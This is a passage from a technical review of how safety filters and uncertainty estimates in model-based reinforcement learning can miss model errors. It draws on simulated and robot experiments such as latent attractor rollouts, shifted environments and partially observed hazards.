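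They compared ACoFi with a fixed threshold in two simulations. One was a simple car whose speed or steering they disturbed at random after training, with $\alpha = 0.2$ and 16 runs per setting. The other was CarGoal, a Safety Gymnasium navigation task, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and 25 runs. The table gives the average number of unsafe steps per run, out of about 600 for the simple car and 1,000 for CarGoal:

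| Setting | No filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car, as in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Disturbed speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Disturbed steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both disturbed | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| CarGoal | 287.2 | 140.1 | 19.9 |

On CarGoal, both filters reduced the number of goals reached per run, from 5.92 with the unfiltered policy to 1.16 with the fixed threshold and 0.80 with ACoFi. With $\alpha = 0.4$, ACoFi reached 1.32 goals with 44.0 unsafe steps, which is better than the fixed threshold on both measures.

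A step counts as unsafe when the learned safety value falls below a limit, not when the car collides, so the experiment evaluates the filter with the same network whose errors the filter is supposed to correct. The guarantee has the same weakness, because ACoFi measures an error by comparing the network's estimate before a step with a value based largely on its estimate afterwards. If the network overestimates how hard a car can brake, the two values can agree at every step until the car is too close to the wall to stop.

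## When uncertainty estimates miss the model's errors

ACoFi can miss an error because it compares two estimates from the same network. An ensemble compares several networks, but these usually share their training data, inputs and design, so they tend to make the same errors. When their predictions are wrong in the same way, an agent that relies on disagreement to detect uncertainty won't act more cautiously.

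### How an ensemble can agree and be wrong

A car that decelerates at 4 m/s² needs $v^2/8$ metres to stop from speed $v$. Suppose an agent has recorded 10,000 stops from speeds spread evenly between 0 and 10 m/s. It fits five straight lines, each to its own resample of the data. No straight line can follow the curve. The best one is about $1.25v - 2.08$, and all five come close to it. For a speed of 10 m/s they might predict:

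| Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.39 m | 10.41 m | 10.42 m | 10.43 m | 10.45 m | 12.5 m |

The predictions have a standard deviation of 0.02 metres, but they are wrong by 2.1 metres. An agent that trusted them would hit a wall at about 4 m/s. With a hundred times as much data, the standard deviation would shrink to about 0.002 metres, but the error would stay the same. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error "model inadequacy", meaning error that the best-fitting model still has after epistemic uncertainty is gone.

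A neural network could fit this curve easily, but its inputs may leave out something important. Suppose half the recorded stops were on dry roads, where the car needs 10 metres, and half on wet roads, where it needs 16.7. If the inputs don't include the state of the road, every network learns to predict the average, 13.3 metres. A probabilistic network would still model the variation as noise. If all the recorded stops were on dry roads, the data wouldn't contain this variation, and every network would predict 10 metres with low uncertainty.

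A model can also become out of date. If the brakes wear after training, the speeds and actions still resemble those in the training data, so the networks' predictions still agree. Gaussian processes have the same weakness, since their standard deviation does not depend on the observed outcomes.

### Latent rollouts that return to familiar states

Berger and colleagues found another way disagreement can fail, in the recurrent state-space models that Dreamer agents use. They tested one version with a continuous random part in its latent state and one with a categorical part. The four simulated tasks were swinging up a pole and making three robots run or hop. For each version and task, they trained five agents for a million steps and used five extra networks to measure disagreement about each latent transition.

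To compare latent predictions with the simulator, they trained another network to decode body positions from the latent state. They ran the trained policy inside the model for 50 steps, replayed its actions in the simulator and compared the positions. For each agent, they did this ten times from each of the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest.

From familiar starting states, position errors built up while disagreement stayed low. From unfamiliar ones, disagreement started high but quickly fell to the same low level, even though errors kept building up. Both versions of the model behaved this way.

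Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which rollouts drift towards latent states that are common in the training data. For example, if almost all the training images show a robot running upright, a rollout that starts with the robot falling may soon show it running again. Because the networks were trained mostly on running, their predictions agree at every later step, even though the real robot is on the floor.

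In rollouts from 1,000 random starting states per agent, the model also systematically predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. Its reward predictions were accurate when it received a new image at every step. The familiar states probably come largely from successful behaviour, so drifting towards them would raise the predicted reward. The policy was also trained to maximise predicted reward in this model, so ordinary model exploitation may explain part of the overestimate.

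For comparison, Berger and colleagues ran a probabilistic ensemble that predicts a running robot's joint positions and speeds directly. From an unfamiliar state, its rollout became unstable, and both the error and the disagreement were high. The disagreement therefore signaled the error, as an uncertainty estimate should. However, the comparison is a single qualitative example from a different simulated robot, and they describe the attractor patterns as observations, not definitive findings.

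The main experiment also has limits. The paper plots the errors over time but gives no summary statistics, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The unfamiliar starting states were chosen for their high disagreement, so disagreement would probably have fallen somewhat even without an attractor. Disagreement also measures uncertainty about a single step, while position errors accumulate over many, so the error can grow even if disagreement stays constant. The study did not test a running total of uncertainty like the one Infoprop uses.

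### Disagreement away from the policy's own data

In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested how well disagreement ranks predictions by their error. The first test used PreJEPA, a world model that predicts features extracted by a pretrained image network. Five predictors modelled Cheetah, a simulated running robot, using the same image network but different random starting weights.

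The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 in situations and actions typical of a trained policy. Under random actions it was 0.027, which is indistinguishable from zero. If disagreement and error followed a joint normal distribution, the prediction with less disagreement would be the more accurate of two about 74% of the time in the first case and 51% in the second. The correlation weakened when either the starting situations or the actions moved away from those usual for the policy.

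This is a problem for safe exploration, because an agent needs its uncertainty estimate most when it tries something new. But the result does not hold for every latent model. Vakalis later tested separately trained models of two other types over a range of situations and actions. The table also shows what happened when disagreement was combined with a measure of distance from the training data:

| Model | Disagreement alone | Disagreement and distance | Distance alone |
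|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.756 | 0.521 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.388 | 0.140 |

The combination slightly improved the ranking for PreJEPA but worsened it for the other two models. Disagreement was therefore the better general-purpose signal, although it was far from reliable for LeWorldModel. All three tests used Cheetah and measured ranking, not coverage.

### Accurate rewards and wrong action effects

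A model can also predict rewards well but predict the effects of actions poorly. Vakalis examined five published TD-MPC2 models of different sizes on Cheetah. He used a linear readout to extract physical quantities from each model's latent state, then compared the model's predictions of these quantities with what happened in the simulator under the same actions.

Models that predicted the effects of actions less accurately produced lower returns when used for planning (rank correlation −0.90). Their reward errors varied little, from 0.03 to 0.09. The largest model, with 317 million parameters, predicted rewards nearly as well as any other, but it had the worst errors in predicting the effects of actions, and its return collapsed.

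With only five models, one in 24 random orderings would give a correlation of −0.90 or below. The models are also not independent, because they share a training recipe. The result is a reason to be cautious about relying on reward accuracy, but it is not a reliable way to choose a model.

A more detailed test compared the effects of different motor pulses from the same starting state. Three LeWorldModel networks contained enough information to recover Cheetah's current speed, but they predicted each pulse's effect on speed five steps later less accurately than a prediction of no change would have. The overall predicted change in the latent state pointed in roughly the right direction, but the part that determined speed pointed in an almost unrelated direction and was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. A general measure of latent prediction error could therefore have missed the problem.

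The failure was less severe elsewhere. Five PreJEPA models mostly underestimated the effect, and on a task with a spinning object, only one of three LeWorldModel networks did worse than predicting no effect. These tests covered only two tasks, one physical quantity in each, and five steps. They did not examine whether choosing models by this measure would improve planning.

### Where disagreement does track error

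The evidence is stronger for models that predict measured states such as joint positions. Frauenknecht and colleagues map an ensemble's disagreement and its true prediction error, and both are low near the training data and high away from it. UPSi, a safety filter that builds on this, uses an ensemble to calculate which states a robot could reach and checks the robot's actions against those states. Frauenknecht and colleagues report that a simplified version substantially reduced failures during training.

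They treat disagreement as a sign of error, assuming the model has enough capacity, which the five straight lines lacked. They also say that latent models behave fundamentally differently and that uncertainty in them has not been studied enough.

Eisele and colleagues ran the most direct check of whether low uncertainty means low error, using a cart-and-pole task. The test covered about 420,000 state-action pairs for each of five models, and predictions classed as certain were always within 0.01 of the true next state.

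The test conditions were favourable because the model observed all four state variables, the dynamics did not change, and neural networks can fit them well. Eisele and colleagues also included random actions in the initial data, partly to make the uncertainty estimates reliable. A robot that had recorded only its usual actions might get the same false agreement as PreJEPA did under random actions. Eisele and colleagues checked only single steps, so their test does not show how errors build up over a rollout.

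Some image-based results are encouraging as well. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 tasks. They tested three warning signals on about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames:

- how much a predicted latent state changes when the model decodes it into an image and encodes it again,
- how much the prediction moves during the last stages of generating it,
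- how much predictions vary when the model generates the same next state several times from different random noise.

Each signal tracked the real rollout error after adjustment for the amount of motion in the scene. Errors were concentrated where training data were sparse. When the agent used the signals to choose what data to collect, 50 real trajectories were enough to adapt the model to a new environment.

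These results are compatible with the attractor effect. The held-out sequences came from the training tasks, so they did not test how the signals behave when a rollout leaves familiar states and then returns to them. Hansen and Wang also describe a model that shows an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a different, familiar one. Such an image could go through decoding and encoding almost unchanged, because that test never compares it with the real maze. Varying the noise in one network measures the spread of its predictions, which is not the same as how little the network has learned about the dynamics.

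Disagreement among the models is therefore most informative when the inputs contain all the relevant information, the models can represent the dynamics, and the data come from the current environment and cover the actions the agent is considering. In a long rollout, the agent also has to detect the step at which the predicted states stop resembling the training data, because later ones may resemble it again.

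### What this could mean for safe agents

The studies by Berger and colleagues and by Vakalis measured prediction errors and rewards, not constraint violations, so their implications for safety are inferred. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues more generally that prediction accuracy alone does not establish relevance to a safety claim.

The attractor effect could make a pessimistic cost too low in two ways at once. Suppose a manoeuvre leaves a robot scraping along a wall for the last 6 of 15 steps, so its true cost is 6. In the latent rollout, the robot drifts back to open floor, and the predicted cost is 0. Disagreement is 0.5 for the first two steps and 0.05 for the other 13. With a penalty weight of 1, the pessimistic cost is

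$$0 + 2\times 0.5 + 13\times 0.05 = 1.65.$$

A weight of 4 would raise the estimated cost to 6.6, enough to cover the true cost. But it would also add 3 to the estimated cost of an ordinary, safe rollout with a disagreement of 0.05 at every step. A designer can't choose the right weight using only a rollout that doesn't show the collision.

Taking the highest cost among several world models, as LAMBDA and ActSafe do, would not help if all of them drifted back to safe states. It is unknown whether this happens. Berger and colleagues added one-step predictors to a single world model, while ActSafe uses an ensemble of complete world models. LAMBDA also limits its rollouts to 15 steps and starts them from recorded images, so they have less time to drift.

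A filter that checks one step ahead from a new image should be less vulnerable than a policy trained on long rollouts. In the study, disagreement was high at the start of unfamiliar rollouts, so a filter could still reject the first unfamiliar transition. But many latent filters also use a safety value learned from long rollouts. If those rollouts return to safe states too easily, the value will be too high even when the one-step check works.

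Cost models may make similar errors about the effects of actions. A network can accurately predict the costs in recorded data and still misjudge whether steering left or right would avoid a collision. To detect such errors, a designer would have to try different actions from the same state and compare the predicted costs with the real ones.

Results from existing safety experiments are better than these inferences might suggest. UNISafe, which measures disagreement in a latent model, greatly reduced the number of toppled Jenga towers. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) tested an image-based safety policy in a simple simulated system, using 250 starting states that an ideal controller could keep safe. The policy kept the system safe for 240 of these starting states, compared with 246 for a policy with access to the true state. A latent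 model can evidently support safe control when the hazard is visible and the data are suitable.

### When the environment changes

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested latent filters in a changed environment. Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement stayed low throughout the state space, including inside the zone. In the paper's example, UNISafe, ACoFi and a filter without any uncertainty estimate all reacted too little, and the car collided with an obstacle.

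After every action, the paper's own filter measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the new image. It then uses adaptive conformal inference to turn recent errors into a radius around the next prediction, and searches within that radius for the latent state with the lowest safety value. If that value is too low, the safety policy takes over.

When the car entered the slippery zone, the prediction error rose, the radius grew and the filter steered the car away in time. In simulation and on hardware, the method had significantly fewer failures than earlier latent filters and still let the robot complete its tasks.

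Observed errors can reveal a change that disagreement misses, but like other adaptive conformal methods, the filter reacts only after the change has affected the system. It starts with the largest permitted radius, a cautious choice that helps while it has few observations. That maximum comes from earlier calibration trajectories, and the coverage theorem assumes that the new trajectory is exchangeable with them. If the calibration data contain no slippery zones, the theorem doesn't cover a new trajectory that enters one, which is when the method is most needed.

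### Hazards missing from the model

Comparing predictions with observations also fails if the observations don't show the hazard. The robot experiments in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* include two examples. In one, a robot held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C. In the other, it tilted an opaque bottle that could be empty or full of rice.

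With only a colour camera, the wax filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it lifted the pan every time. The colour-only filter did tend to intervene, often well before the wax overheated. But the safety policy it switched to usually left the pan where it was, because the model had not learned that lifting it would help.

A camera can show that a bottle has spilled but not whether it is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor did this only once.

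A classifier's accuracy can hide information missing from its inputs. One classifier identified overheated wax with 87% accuracy from colour images and 97% from infrared images. Most recorded states were safe, so always answering "safe" would also have scored well. The two kinds of image differed more in how much of the uncertainty about safety they removed, which was 22% for colour and 80% for infrared.

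Extra sensors can help even if the robot has them only during training. When the wax model learned to reconstruct infrared images from colour ones, its safety policy lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The colour images still contained little information about temperature, so the filter intervened earlier than necessary and at more varied temperatures.

For the bottle, the researchers used conformal prediction to lower the risk threshold at which the robot switched to its fallback plan. The threshold had to fall to 2% with the camera alone, compared with 24% with touch. Both versions then spilled rice in 14% of trials with a full bottle, close to the target of 12%. With an empty bottle, the robot completed the harmless pouring motion in 60% of trials with touch but only 18% without it. Calibration made the camera-only robot safer by making it refuse most pours, because it still couldn't tell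 a full bottle from an empty one.

A hazard can also be clearly visible and still be missing from the latent state. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tests a world model on a simulated ball moving through a maze with walls and a movable block. The test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, which made the same action dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The world model gave the two scenes in each pair almost identical latent states, and its filter did not distinguish the dangerous scene from the safe one in any pair.

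An ensemble built on this latent state could not have solved the problem, because its networks would receive almost the same input for both scenes.

Mootz and colleagues calibrated the filter to accept about 2% of dangerous actions. It accepted 1.8% of them overall but 15.3% of those that were dangerous because of the block. The filter met its average target because it handled the walls well. Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped only a little. Training a separate image encoder on the safety labels worked much better:

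| | World model's latent state | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions accepted, all causes | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Dangerous actions accepted, caused by the block | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 16.1% |
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 86% |
| Reachable goals reached with a planner | 39% | 72% |
| Episodes ending in contact with the block | 3% | 1% |
| Episodes ending in contact with a wall | 1% | 6% |

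With the separate-encoder filter, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter. This filter allowed more wall contacts than the other one, which had stopped the ball short of its goal in 61% of the episodes with a reachable goal. The results come from one maze and one world model. A separate encoder can recover information that the world model discards, but not information that its inputs lack. If the block were hidden from the camera, both filters would miss it.
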